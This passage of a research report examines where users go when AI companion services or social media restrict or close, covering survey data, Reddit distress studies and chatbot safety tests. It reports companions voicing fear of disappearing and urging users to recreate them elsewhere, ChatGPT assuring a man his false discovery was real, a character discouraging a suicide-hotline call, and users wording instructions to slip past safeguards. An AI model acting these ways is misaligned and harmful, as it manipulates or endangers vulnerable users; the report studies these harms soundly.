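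The time of year may also have affected the results. The first survey ran late in the Australian school year and in the early summer holidays, and the second ran during term. eSafety gives this as a possible reason why children reported doing more homework, and it could also affect how often they message their friends. eSafety says it cannot yet tell whether the changes were a response to the law or ordinary fluctuation. The analysis also lacks a comparison group of older teenagers, who would have experienced the same seasons without the ban.

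The result for AI is similarly hard to interpret. The survey covered chatbots, assistants and companions in a single question, so a child who used a homework chatbot less and a companion service more might have given the same answer both times. The results therefore cannot show whether children moved from one kind of product to another.

Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the ban. Some children may have begun to hide their use, and some parents may have assumed that the ban had ended it. Parents may also have been unusually attentive during the publicity before the ban. Whatever the reason, parents are less likely to help a child who gets into trouble online if they do not know the child is using social media.

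Surveys of parents may therefore also overstate how well the ban works. In June, The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gave figures from the regulator in which account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, a much larger drop than children reported in the July results. If the June figures came from parents, a rise in the number who didn't know about their children's accounts could explain part of the difference.

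### Other measurements of the ban

*Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers on either side of the age limit. The researchers recruited 436 people aged 12 to 16 before the ban and questioned 408 of them again roughly three months after it began. Their main analysis used a regression discontinuity design, which assumes that people just under 16 are otherwise similar to people just over 16. If the ban works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

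The study found no clear jump in daily use, but it had little chance of detecting one. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83 points, which includes almost any effect the ban could have had. The estimate used only the 87 participants closest to age 16, and the researchers had designed the study to detect a 45-point difference, which would have required a very successful ban.

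The simpler figures are more suggestive of an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. If the older group shows what would have happened to the younger one without the ban, the ban reduced daily use by about 18 percentage points. But the older group had only 100 members, and the two groups could have changed differently for other reasons. Daily use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

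Barnes and colleagues also asked directly about replacements, including AI companions. Depending on the age group, 23–40% of participants said they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, and 8–12% said they had spent more. For messaging apps, 20–54% reported more time and 3–13% less. More participants also reported an increase than a decrease in outdoor play and recreation, while there was no clear tendency for gaming or for social media that the ban did not cover.

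This is weak evidence against a rush from social media to AI companions, because it depends on teenagers' memories of how they spent their time several months earlier. They may also have preferred to report more time outdoors and less with a chatbot. The ranges include participants aged 16 or over, whom the ban did not affect, so the answers could reflect the summer or a passing fashion as easily as the law.

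Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, surveyed Australian teenagers four months after the same ban began and found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with it. Two months later, that had fallen to about 5%. Teenagers said that two out of three of their peers would have to comply before they would, and they regarded those who did comply as less popular. *Why Bans Fail*, a research brief by the Becker Friedman Institute (2026), contrasts this with smoking among young adults, where well-connected people tended to quit together.

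A teenager who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends who stay, but one who leaves a chatbot usually does not. Teenagers therefore have one less reason to evade a chatbot restriction. They also have one less reason to stay with a particular chatbot, because they can switch without persuading anyone else to join them. The social pressure that Bursztyn and colleagues found can't be used to predict how many chatbot users would evade a ban, or how many would move to another product.

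A later survey suggests that little had changed by mid-2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a JAMA Pediatrics study in which researchers surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Of these, 57 had lost an account because of the ban, but 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 had lost one account and still had another. The teenagers' daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024.

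### Too few children lost access

It is hard to learn about displacement from Australia's ban, mainly because the ban displaced so few people. In the regulator's survey, 13% of children had an account on a restricted platform before the ban and no such account three months later. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, still used such a platform without an account. Only 3% of the sample, or about 24 children, had lost their accounts and not used any restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

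If half of those 24 had started talking to an AI companion instead, the rate of displacement would have been very high and worrying. Yet the share of companion users in the whole sample would have risen by only 1.5 percentage points, which ordinary changes over three months could easily hide. The finding of no significant change in AI use is therefore compatible with anything from no displacement to a great deal of it among the children who actually lost access.

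Most children did not need to look for an alternative. Among those who still had accounts, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said that a platform had checked their age and got it wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN. Few teenagers in Australia had a reason to try one, so the low figure does not show that they lack the skill or the will. Pornhub's users, by contrast, faced a real block and often evaded it.

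Barnes and colleagues contrast Australia with Britain, where they report that access to pornography sites fell by 30–50% after age checks began, while subscriptions to some VPN services rose by more than 1,000%. If the drop in access was measured by where visitors appeared to be, some of the people who seemed to leave were probably still visiting the same sites through a VPN.

Enforcement in Australia may become stricter. The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) reported in October that the government planned to take Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to court. The law is also being challenged, and ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) covered the hearings in November. If platforms start to remove most under-16s, many more children will have to find something else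 to do, and later surveys will show much more about where they go.

The regulator, eSafety, scheduled its six-month survey for June and July 2026, but in late October EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) was still reporting the three-month results. In later reports, with larger samples, eSafety intends to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. This comparison could mislead, because children who care most about social media will try hardest to keep an account, and those who lose one may have been less interested to begin with. Researchers could make a fairer comparison between children whose ages the platforms checked in the first few months and similar children whose ages they had not yet checked. Enforcement was erratic, so whether a platform checked a particular child early probably depended partly on chance.

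The smartphone tracking could then record how many fewer hours these children spent on restricted platforms and how many of those hours went to each alternative, as Comscore's software did for adults. To find out whether any went to products like the one the fifteen-year-old moved to, the researchers would have to count companion services separately from the chatbots that children use for homework.

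## Distress measured when AI companion services changed or closed

People who lost access to Pornhub under the state laws could replace it within seconds, but users of a companion service may be attached to one character, which the company can change or remove at any time. If that happens, some may move to another product, while others may stay or stop using AI and still suffer from the loss. Researchers have begun to measure this distress but know very little about where users go.

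### Three services that changed

Replika's companions stopped taking part in erotic role-play in February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to an order from Italy's data protection authority, which cited reports that minors could see sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed the feature worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

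De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from before and after the removal and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They also surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. They recruited these users from Reddit communities about Replika, so they were probably unusually devoted.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. After the first withdrawal, in August 2025, it restored the model for paying subscribers because users objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). It retired the model again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). If that is a share of all users, the share among subscribers who could choose it was higher.

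Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* reported on 29 October 2025 that Character.AI would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits over harm to children. Until then, the company limited them to two hours of chat a day. It had good reason to act. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls a character on the site that discouraged a tester from contacting a suicide hotline.

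Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and warned that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it has since chosen Smirks and Pangs, which bid over $32 million and plans to keep the platform running, but will not receive the accounts of under-18s. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

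### Thirty changes to companion services

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The researchers searched for news of changes to 79 popular apps from Google Play, then searched separately for services that had closed. Sixteen of the platforms were dedicated companions, including three mental health chatbots and a robot. The other three were general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT.

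| What the company did | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a character, a model or the whole service | 11 | Soulmate, a companion service, closed |
| Limited how much people could chat or how much history they kept | 7 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Limited what people could talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic conversations for teenagers |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | An update made GPT-4o excessively flattering |
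| Closed one way of reaching the service | 2 | SpicyChat lost its iPhone app |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |

Do and colleagues included a change only if they found evidence that users had reacted badly to it, except when users had lost their companion altogether. Because this leaves out changes that nobody minded, the average effect in their collection is probably larger than the effect of a typical change.

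Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the 30 changes, commercial or organisational circumstances for 11 and product development for five, with one change counted twice. Fewer than 15 of the changes were safeguards, because the safety and regulation category also includes changes such as Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims.

Do and colleagues then rated each change as high or low on four risk factors, using only information available before users reacted. The most important factor turned out to be relational discontinuity, which they rated high for the 22 changes that removed or severely limited something people relied on to keep up the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. They also rated transition-support deficit high for 22 changes, because the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary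 access to the old model. Communication deficit was high for the 20 changes that companies did not explain adequately in advance, and population vulnerability was high for the nine that directly affected groups such as children or people with mental health conditions.

Safety or regulatory concerns prompted all five restrictions on what people could talk about, and each restriction took away something that mattered to the relationship. None came with adequate notice, and only one with practical help. A company may be unable to add a content filter without disrupting some relationships, but it can usually warn people and let them save their conversations. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users get no closure when these relationships end and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for them.

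### Measuring distress in Reddit posts

For 19 of the 30 events, Do and colleagues found a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the platforms, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it began.

Software labelled each post or comment for anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness, and the researchers calculated the daily share that expressed each one. They measured grief with a list of words scored for how positive or negative they are and how emotionally intense they are. The intensity score is called grief activation.

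They analysed these daily figures with an interrupted time-series model. It estimates the trend before a change, continues that trend past the starting date and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. In simplified form, the expected level on day t is

y(t) = b + g × t + C(t) + J + k × t

Here b is the starting level, g is the trend before the change, and C(t) adjusts for what was happening elsewhere on Reddit that day. J is the immediate jump when the change begins, and k is the shift in the daily trend afterward. The last two terms are zero before the change.

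The adjustment C(t) comes from three comparison communities, which discuss films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. If upsetting news makes people more anxious across Reddit, anxiety should also rise in these communities, and the model can subtract that shared rise. The model also analyses all 19 events together, so the estimate for an event with noisy data also draws on data from similar events.

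The software labeled about 90% of posts correctly in the mental health communities it was trained on, but it may be less accurate here because people write differently about companions. Someone who writes that a company killed her companion is upset, but she hasn't said that she wants to die. False alarms can also outnumber correct flags when suicidal posts are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 posts are suicidal and the software mislabels 10% of both suicidal and other posts, it would flag 18 suicidal posts and 98 others. Changes in the daily share of flagged posts could still be informative if the false alarm rate stayed constant, but a sudden burst of posts about death and loss might raise it.

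### Anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and grief

Four of the measures rose immediately after a change with an average mix of risk factors.

| Measure | Immediate change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Odds of stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Odds of suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Grief activation | +0.23 standard deviations | about −0.1 to +0.6 |

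The odds of a label are the number of posts with it divided by the number without it. If the software had labeled 100 of every 1,000 posts as suicidal before a change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that number to about 110.

The intervals for suicidal expression and grief activation include zero. Do and colleagues still report both increases because they chose which effects to report using a rule about direction, and they expect at most 5% of the reported effects to have the wrong sign. Suicidal expression therefore probably rose, but the increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter. They report no average change in depression or loneliness.

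Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the initial increase would disappear after about 15 days, roughly when the data end. But the rate is uncertain, and Do and colleagues report no similar average decline for anxiety or suicidal expression.

### Which risk factors mattered

Relational discontinuity, where a change took away part of the relationship, made the most consistent difference. Compared with other changes, it raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% (95% interval 10% to 91%) and the odds of loneliness by a further 35%. Stress, depression and grief activation also rose more, but these estimates are less certain. However, grief-related language was more positive after these changes, perhaps because people wrote affectionate farewells.

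A lack of practical help was associated with a further 49% increase in the odds of loneliness. Under the model, the odds would be about twice as high after a change with both factors as after a change with neither (1.35 × 1.49 ≈ 2.0). The odds ratio for missing help fell by about 3.8% a day, and at that rate the difference would disappear in ten or eleven days. Companies that help their users differ in other ways from those that don't, so the comparison can't prove that the help itself prevented loneliness. But an export button is cheap, and the evidence seems good enough to justify offering one.

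Poor communication was linked to a gradual rise in depression, but not to a larger immediate jump. This is weak evidence against giving notice because the communication ratings were crude, counting Soulmate's notice of about a week as adequate. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss.

They also found no clear effect of population vulnerability. This doesn't mean children cope as well as adults, because few of the events specifically affected vulnerable people, and the communities include many unaffected users. When Character.AI excluded under-18s, for instance, adults in its Reddit community could still chat as before, and their posts would have diluted any sign of distress among teenagers.

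### Limits of the Reddit evidence

These results describe communities rather than individual users. The share of distressed posts can rise because users become more distressed, or because already upset users post more while contented users stay quiet. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people through the change, preferably with a clinical questionnaire before and after.

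In the model, each change also begins on a single day. Character.AI announced its ban 27 days before the deadline and imposed a time limit in between. If researchers use the announcement as the start date, their two-week study period ends before the ban takes full effect. If they use the deadline, any distress during the previous four weeks is counted as part of the normal level, which makes the increase look smaller.

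Replika restored its feature about seven weeks after the Italian order, so the two-week window was too short to capture any relief or lasting resentment that followed. It would also miss users who moved to a new companion in the third week, and those who moved earlier but did not post about it.

### Distress without migration

Researchers can't estimate migration from a rise in distress, because a safety change can upset people without making any of them leave. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its users could stay in ChatGPT and talk to a newer model, and some of the most distressed may have done so. Other people may leave a service without complaint because they know a better one.

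Distress is still part of a safeguard's effect on total harm, but the worked example with products A and B left it out. In the version where B had 5 incidents per 1,000 hours, the safeguard reduced the total from 2.0 incidents to 1.4. If the change also caused more than 0.6 incidents of similar seriousness, the safeguard would have increased total harm, even though displacement alone did not cancel the benefit. But much of this distress may be temporary, while a safeguard keeps preventing incidents as long as it is in place. Unless the distress leads to a suicide, the benefit of a useful safeguard over a year or more could easily outweigh a fortnight of distress.

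Companies can measure this distress without looking at other products. They could introduce a change for a random group of existing users first and ask everyone about their wellbeing, including those who stop using the service. Standard safety tests would miss the distress because they rely on simulated users, who have no relationship to lose.

### Where the users went

There appears to be no good published data that tracks people from Replika, GPT-4o or Character.AI to other products. The available figures come from website traffic, app use and developers' own claims.

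Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb of about 184 million monthly visits to Character.AI's website around the time of the ban. Even a sharp fall in visits would not show whether teenagers or adults had left, or where they had gone. Similarweb listed PolyBuzz, another companion service, as Character.AI's top competitor in November 2025 (Similarweb, 2025) and January 2026 (Similarweb, 2026). These lists rank similar websites, so PolyBuzz could come first without gaining any users from Character.AI.

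Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok* reports that 1.9% of Australian children used PolyBuzz in 2025, for an average of 47 minutes a day, according to data from Qustodio, which makes parental-control software. Character.AI's ban was fully in force for only the last five weeks of that year, so we can't tell from this figure how many of these children moved to PolyBuzz because of the ban.

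Character.AI's ban took effect 15 days before Australia's social media ban, which also complicates the Australian research on social media. Some of the teenagers who told Barnes and colleagues that they were spending less time with AI companions may have cut back because Character.AI no longer let them chat.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) comes closest to identifying where users went. It describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives to Character.AI, and small developers who advertised there. Minh Luong said his platform, OpenCharacter, drew users from Character.AI communities "almost immediately" and now had 100,000 users in total. OpenCharacter let people use models without safeguards. Another developer, Noé Campo, had nearly 400 users on Seewa AI and could read all their conversations, although the site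 told them their chats were encrypted.

These accounts make it very likely that some users moved to less protected services, but they can't show how many, because the developers supplied their own figures and did not separate former Character.AI users from everyone else. The figures are also small compared with Character.AI's. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), Character.AI still had roughly 12 million monthly users in October 2026, nearly a year after the ban, and at least 2 million of them were children. Even if all of OpenCharacter's users had been children from Character.AI, they would have equalled only about a twentieth of the children who remained. However, there are dozens of such platforms, and even a small number of users moving can matter if the new service is dangerous enough.

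Some people who lost GPT-4o may have moved to another version of the same model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes such efforts shortly before the model's retirement, when OpenAI still offered GPT-4o through its API. Users who reached it that way may have kept a familiar personality but lost some protection, since Kirgis and colleagues found that the model referred users to help far less often through the API. Users' accounts of rebuilding companions can help explain why people do this, but they don't show how common it is.

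Character.AI's sale may soon give researchers a chance to collect better data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, puts the number of minors' accounts at 2.1 million. If the sale goes through as planned around 31 December, these minors will presumably lose whatever access they still have. With families' permission, researchers could install tracking software beforehand on some of their phones, and on the phones of similar children who use other companion services. They could then measure how the children who lost access use the time they had spent on Character.AI, as Brown and colleagues did for adult sites. Researchers would have only a few weeks to prepare, and the results might understate the effect of the original ban, because the children who most wanted to chat may have left a year ago.

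## What users say they take with them to a new AI companion

Some users who lose an AI companion describe where they went next, which traffic figures can't show. In posts, surveys and interviews, they name the services they tried, list what they copied across and say whether they considered the new companion the same as the old one. Most users never post, but these accounts offer clues about how carry-over might work.

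### Moving companions after the Chinese closures

China's national rules on AI that simulates human relationships took effect on 15 July 2026. Around that date, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the custom characters users had created in their general-purpose chatbots, while dedicated companion apps such as Maoxiang and Xingye stayed open with new restrictions. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social media app. They sampled 120 relevant posts and analysed the 89 that were still online, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

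Users tried to save almost everything that made up a companion: its description, the prompts that shaped its behaviour, chat histories, images and voice recordings. Some asked the companion to summarise its personality and their shared memories, and later tested what the new version remembered. They took this material to three kinds of destination, and warned one another about the drawbacks of each.

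| Destination | Drawbacks that users mentioned |
|---|---|
| Another companion service | It might also remove characters or change its model |
| A model reached directly through an API, with the user's own interface | The company that supplies the model could withdraw it |
| A model run at home | It needs a suitable computer and technical skill, and may rarely start a conversation itself |

Many of these moves were partial. Some users kept their old accounts in case the company restored the characters, while talking to a copy elsewhere. When one user was told to rebuild a companion at home, they replied that they had no computer, and someone else suggested saving the records until they could get one. Others said goodbye and did not look for a replacement.

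ByteDance directed users of its chatbot, Doubao, to Maoxiang. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) reports that some people instead uploaded their chat histories to other apps, and that some uninstalled the original app in protest. Because ByteDance owns both Doubao and Maoxiang, it could in principle study how people who moved between them behaved on each. The number of people may be large, since Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, although nobody has published a recent count of its companions.

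These destinations probably differ in safety. Maoxiang has to follow the same national rules as Doubao. Yuan and colleagues cite press reports that Maoxiang reminds users to take a break after two hours and blocks some interactions for minors. People who run a model at home may have no such protections unless they add them themselves. The study did not test any of the destinations, so it can't show whether users who moved were in more danger afterwards.

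### Why the new companion often felt like a stranger

Many users who had copied everything still felt that their companion was gone. One said the new version no longer knew their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. Another found that it still used loving words but without the warmth. A companion could also seem different because the new service lacked a familiar voice or never messaged first. Some users were happier. One reported that conversation still came naturally and the companion remembered details, and another felt that the companion had returned once its character, model and memories were all in place.

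Sixth Tone interviewed several people who had used Doubao. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked for up to two years with a companion based on Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*. Such a character should be relatively easy to recreate on other services because its personality is public. Li built similar characters elsewhere, but none felt right, however she configured them. Tang, who used her characters to develop stories, tried Maoxiang but disliked the advertisements and found that the AI easily slipped out of character. She soon gave up, so the hours she had spent on Doubao did not simply move to Maoxiang.

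This disappointment may limit how much trust users carry over. A person who sees the new companion as a stranger has less reason to confide in it right away, while one who recognises an old friend may trust it fully from the start. If so, better tools for moving companions would spare people some grief but make them more likely to trust a product that hasn't earned it. This is only a hypothesis, because Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much people confided before or after a move.

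The accounts probably overstate how often moves fail, since people who have settled in happily have less reason to write about it. Of the 34 posts sampled from after the closures, 14 had disappeared before the researchers could collect the full discussions, which left less evidence on how people adapted. The researchers also couldn't confirm that every commenter had a companion.

### Copies of Soulmate companions

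People were recreating companions well before the Chinese closures. When the Soulmate app shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks, a communications researcher, asked 58 users about their decisions and how they were coping. Most coped by saving their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform. Many described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users held digital funerals. A few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

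Futurism names Paradot, Chai and Kindroid among the services where Soulmate users could rebuild their companions. When one user, Mike Hepp, learned that Soulmate was closing, he questioned his companion, Sam, and used the answers to imitate Sam's personality on Kindroid. He also gave the new Sam a backstory to explain the move, in which the offices of Soulmate's developers had been destroyed.

One user asked her companion whether she should recreate it elsewhere. It told her not to, and she held a farewell ritual instead. Banks likewise found that users often decided with their companions what to do. The old product can therefore influence whether someone moves, even when its developers have no interest in where users go next.

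### Reasons for leaving

The Chinese and Soulmate users had lost their companions, but people on Reddit also discuss leaving services that are still open. *Technically Love* analysed 3,292 posts from 24 communities, written between 2017 and August 2025 by people who described a romantic relationship with an AI. About a quarter of the posts concerned platform rules and moderation, and the odds of a post being about them rose by about 36% a year. Many of the people who wrote these posts asked for or recommended alternatives, usually because the alternatives allowed more erotic content. Several had left a service because they couldn't reach its staff about deleted chats or unexplained restrictions, but did not give up AI romance.

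About 91% of the people who posted appear in the data only once, so the researchers could not follow individuals from one service to another. Five communities devoted to Replika or Character.AI supplied almost 94% of the posts, so the results mostly reflect complaints about two companies.

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 Reddit posts by people who used Character.AI. Complaints that the chatbots were not sexual enough were far more common than complaints about unwanted advances. The researchers suggest that strict limits could push people towards less regulated services. This is plausible, but the posts they describe show users looking for ways around the filters while staying on Character.AI. Some users wanted to leave because they felt addicted, and they exchanged advice on cutting back, such as taking up new hobbies. People who follow that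 advice may stop using companions altogether.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest accounts of moving between named products. It draws on interviews with 13 people with AI companions, a survey of 43, and an analysis of nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit community about AI partners. None of the 13 had set out to start a romance with an AI. Some had begun by asking for help with work or job applications, others with writing or role-play. People can therefore first get used to confiding in AI through a general-purpose chatbot, as the fifteen-year-old did.

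Many of the people interviewed later took companions from ChatGPT to other products, including Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral's Le Chat and a model run at home, because they felt that OpenAI was inconsiderate of people like them. They usually copied their memory files and custom instructions, which tell a chatbot how to behave. One person reported that her companion on Grok said "all the same things" but was perhaps a little less poetic. Some liked Grok because it had fewer safeguards, but its personality often put them off.

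Many also said that their companions had encouraged the move. One companion expressed panic, and another said it was afraid of disappearing. These replies probably made it harder for people to let go of them. Evaluators could test for this behaviour in a single product by telling a companion that the product will soon close and recording whether the companion pressures the user to recreate it elsewhere.

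### Official tools for moving memories

Anthropic and Google now offer simpler versions of what these users did by hand. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old chatbot. The old chatbot writes a summary of the information it has about them, which they add to Claude's memory. According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, the process works from Gemini as well as ChatGPT and can take up to 24 hours.

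Google's Gemini can import a similar summary. In *Make the switch*, Google's announcement of the feature, Sanglaji says the summary covers people's preferences, relationships and personal context. Engadget's *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data* adds that it may describe how someone usually writes. Gemini can also import whole conversations, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download them from ChatGPT or Claude. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* reports that people can upload up to 5 GB and continue their old conversations in Gemini.

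These tools make it easier for users to leave a product they dislike or no longer trust. They can also give the new chatbot useful context, such as a past crisis. But they remove the period in which a new user decides how much to reveal. If the girl in the opening example gave her chat history to a companion service, it would have months of private things she had said before she had seen how it responded to any of them.

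### Facts and patterns of interaction

A short summary mainly transfers facts, such as the names of someone's family. Custom instructions can also transfer a way of interacting. Some people Lee and colleagues interviewed had written instructions to keep ChatGPT's safeguards from interrupting, including statements that they knew the relationship was a simulation. One had learned to write "glow" instead of "love". Anyone who copies such instructions to a new product also copies their attempts to get around the old product's safeguards. The new chatbot might then respond less cautiously than it would without them, even if its developers had tested it thoroughly with new users.

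A full conversation may carry even more, because it contains the old chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, illustrates the difference between a fresh start and a continued conversation. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, an August 2025 New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, describes how, over about three weeks that May, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had made a major mathematical discovery. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was. He then described the work to Gemini, which told him that the chance of it being true was close to zero, and that answer helped him break free of the delusion.

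Gemini helped correct Brooks's delusion when he described his ideas to it afresh. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Claude parts of his ChatGPT conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. The test used one man's conversation and models from 2025, so current models may do better. It still suggests that someone who wants a second opinion is better off starting a new chat than importing the old one.

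Researchers could test this in a single product. They would give a chatbot the same message from a distressed user under several conditions: with no history, with a summary, with custom instructions copied from another product, and with a full conversation in which another chatbot had encouraged the user's despair. If the replies became less safe as the chatbot received more history, the import itself would be a route to harm, separate from carry-over, which needs no import.

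### Moves that made people feel worse

Some users' attempts to preserve a relationship by moving their companion to a new product caused them pain. One Chinese user wrote that meeting the changed companion after a move felt like losing a lover for the second time.

The account of a Doubao user named Chen comes closest to showing a user carrying a harmful habit to a new product. According to Sixth Tone, she created a companion based on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted, which made it harder to get over him. When Doubao closed the feature, she transferred her data to Maoxiang and paid to create another version of him on a different platform. Neither felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back. Her reliance continued after Doubao closed the feature that had encouraged it, but nothing in her account suggests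 that the new products made it worse.

None of these studies describes someone who moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards and was seriously harmed because of them. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people in serious trouble may stop posting, and those who do post may not know whether another chatbot would have treated them differently. The studies also recorded what people said about their companions but did not assess whether the replies were safe. Doctors who treat people after a crisis involving a chatbot could help fill these gaps by asking patients which other chatbots they had used, when they switched and what they copied across.

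## Differences in safety between products, and how many people use several

Users' descriptions of switching chatbots rarely show whether the new one was safer. Researchers can find out by giving the same messages to many chatbots and comparing the replies. Differences in safety matter more when many people use both safer and less safe products, but surveys have only begun to measure how many do.

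### The same three crises on 25 chatbots

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, compared 15 companion services with 10 general-purpose chatbots, all among the most visited. They left out services with pornographic content and those built for mental health. One researcher posed as the same three teenagers with every chatbot, in scenarios about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

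| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companion services | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate response | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |
| Responded with empathy | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| Was easy to understand | 71.1% | 96.7% |

For appropriateness, empathy and clarity, the table counts only conversations that earned the highest of three marks. Companion services missed the top mark for appropriateness in 77.8% of conversations, about 4.7 times the 16.7% rate for general-purpose chatbots. A middling mark also counts as a miss, so 77.8% isn't the share of companion conversations that were dangerous. Liao and colleagues found a similarly wide gap in crisis referrals using newer products and a different method, so the gap probably isn't just a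 result of one team's scripts.

Averages for a type of product can hide large differences between individual products, as Grok 4.3's poor results in Liao and colleagues' test showed. In Brewster and colleagues' study, 10 of the 45 conversations with companion chatbots earned the top mark for appropriateness. But the study included only one conversation per crisis with each chatbot, which is too few to rank individual products.

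Here, the products that gave worse advice also seemed less empathetic, at least to paediatricians reading transcripts. This is slightly surprising, because Grok sounded sympathetic when it left out medical advice in the earlier voice test. The lack of empathy might alert a new user that something was wrong, but a teenager who had chatted with a favourite character for weeks might take the same reply quite differently.

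Nine of the 15 companion services set a minimum age of 18, so their developers could object that the test's teenagers were too young to use them. But the researchers found age checks on only five of the 15, even though they counted typing in a date of birth as a check.

### Tests that look for different failures

Test results can depend on how a simulated teenager talks. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most chatbots offered crisis resources in tests, including some by Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group. Newer versions responded much better than older ones to direct statements of suicidal intent. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, it received harmful content 44% of the time. A chatbot may recognise a direct statement of intent but still answer a series of questions that together are just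 as worrying.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether 10 therapy and companion bots would endorse harmful or ill-advised ideas proposed by three fictional teenagers. This is closer to the danger in the opening example, where the companion agreed with the girl that nothing would get better. A product that always supplies a crisis number could still endorse such ideas, so the safest product on one measure may not be the safest on another.

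### What four companion companies told a regulator

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required the companies behind four AI companion services to answer questions about their safeguards. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025 and relies on those answers rather than on tests of the chatbots. None of the four services had robust age checks.

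| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
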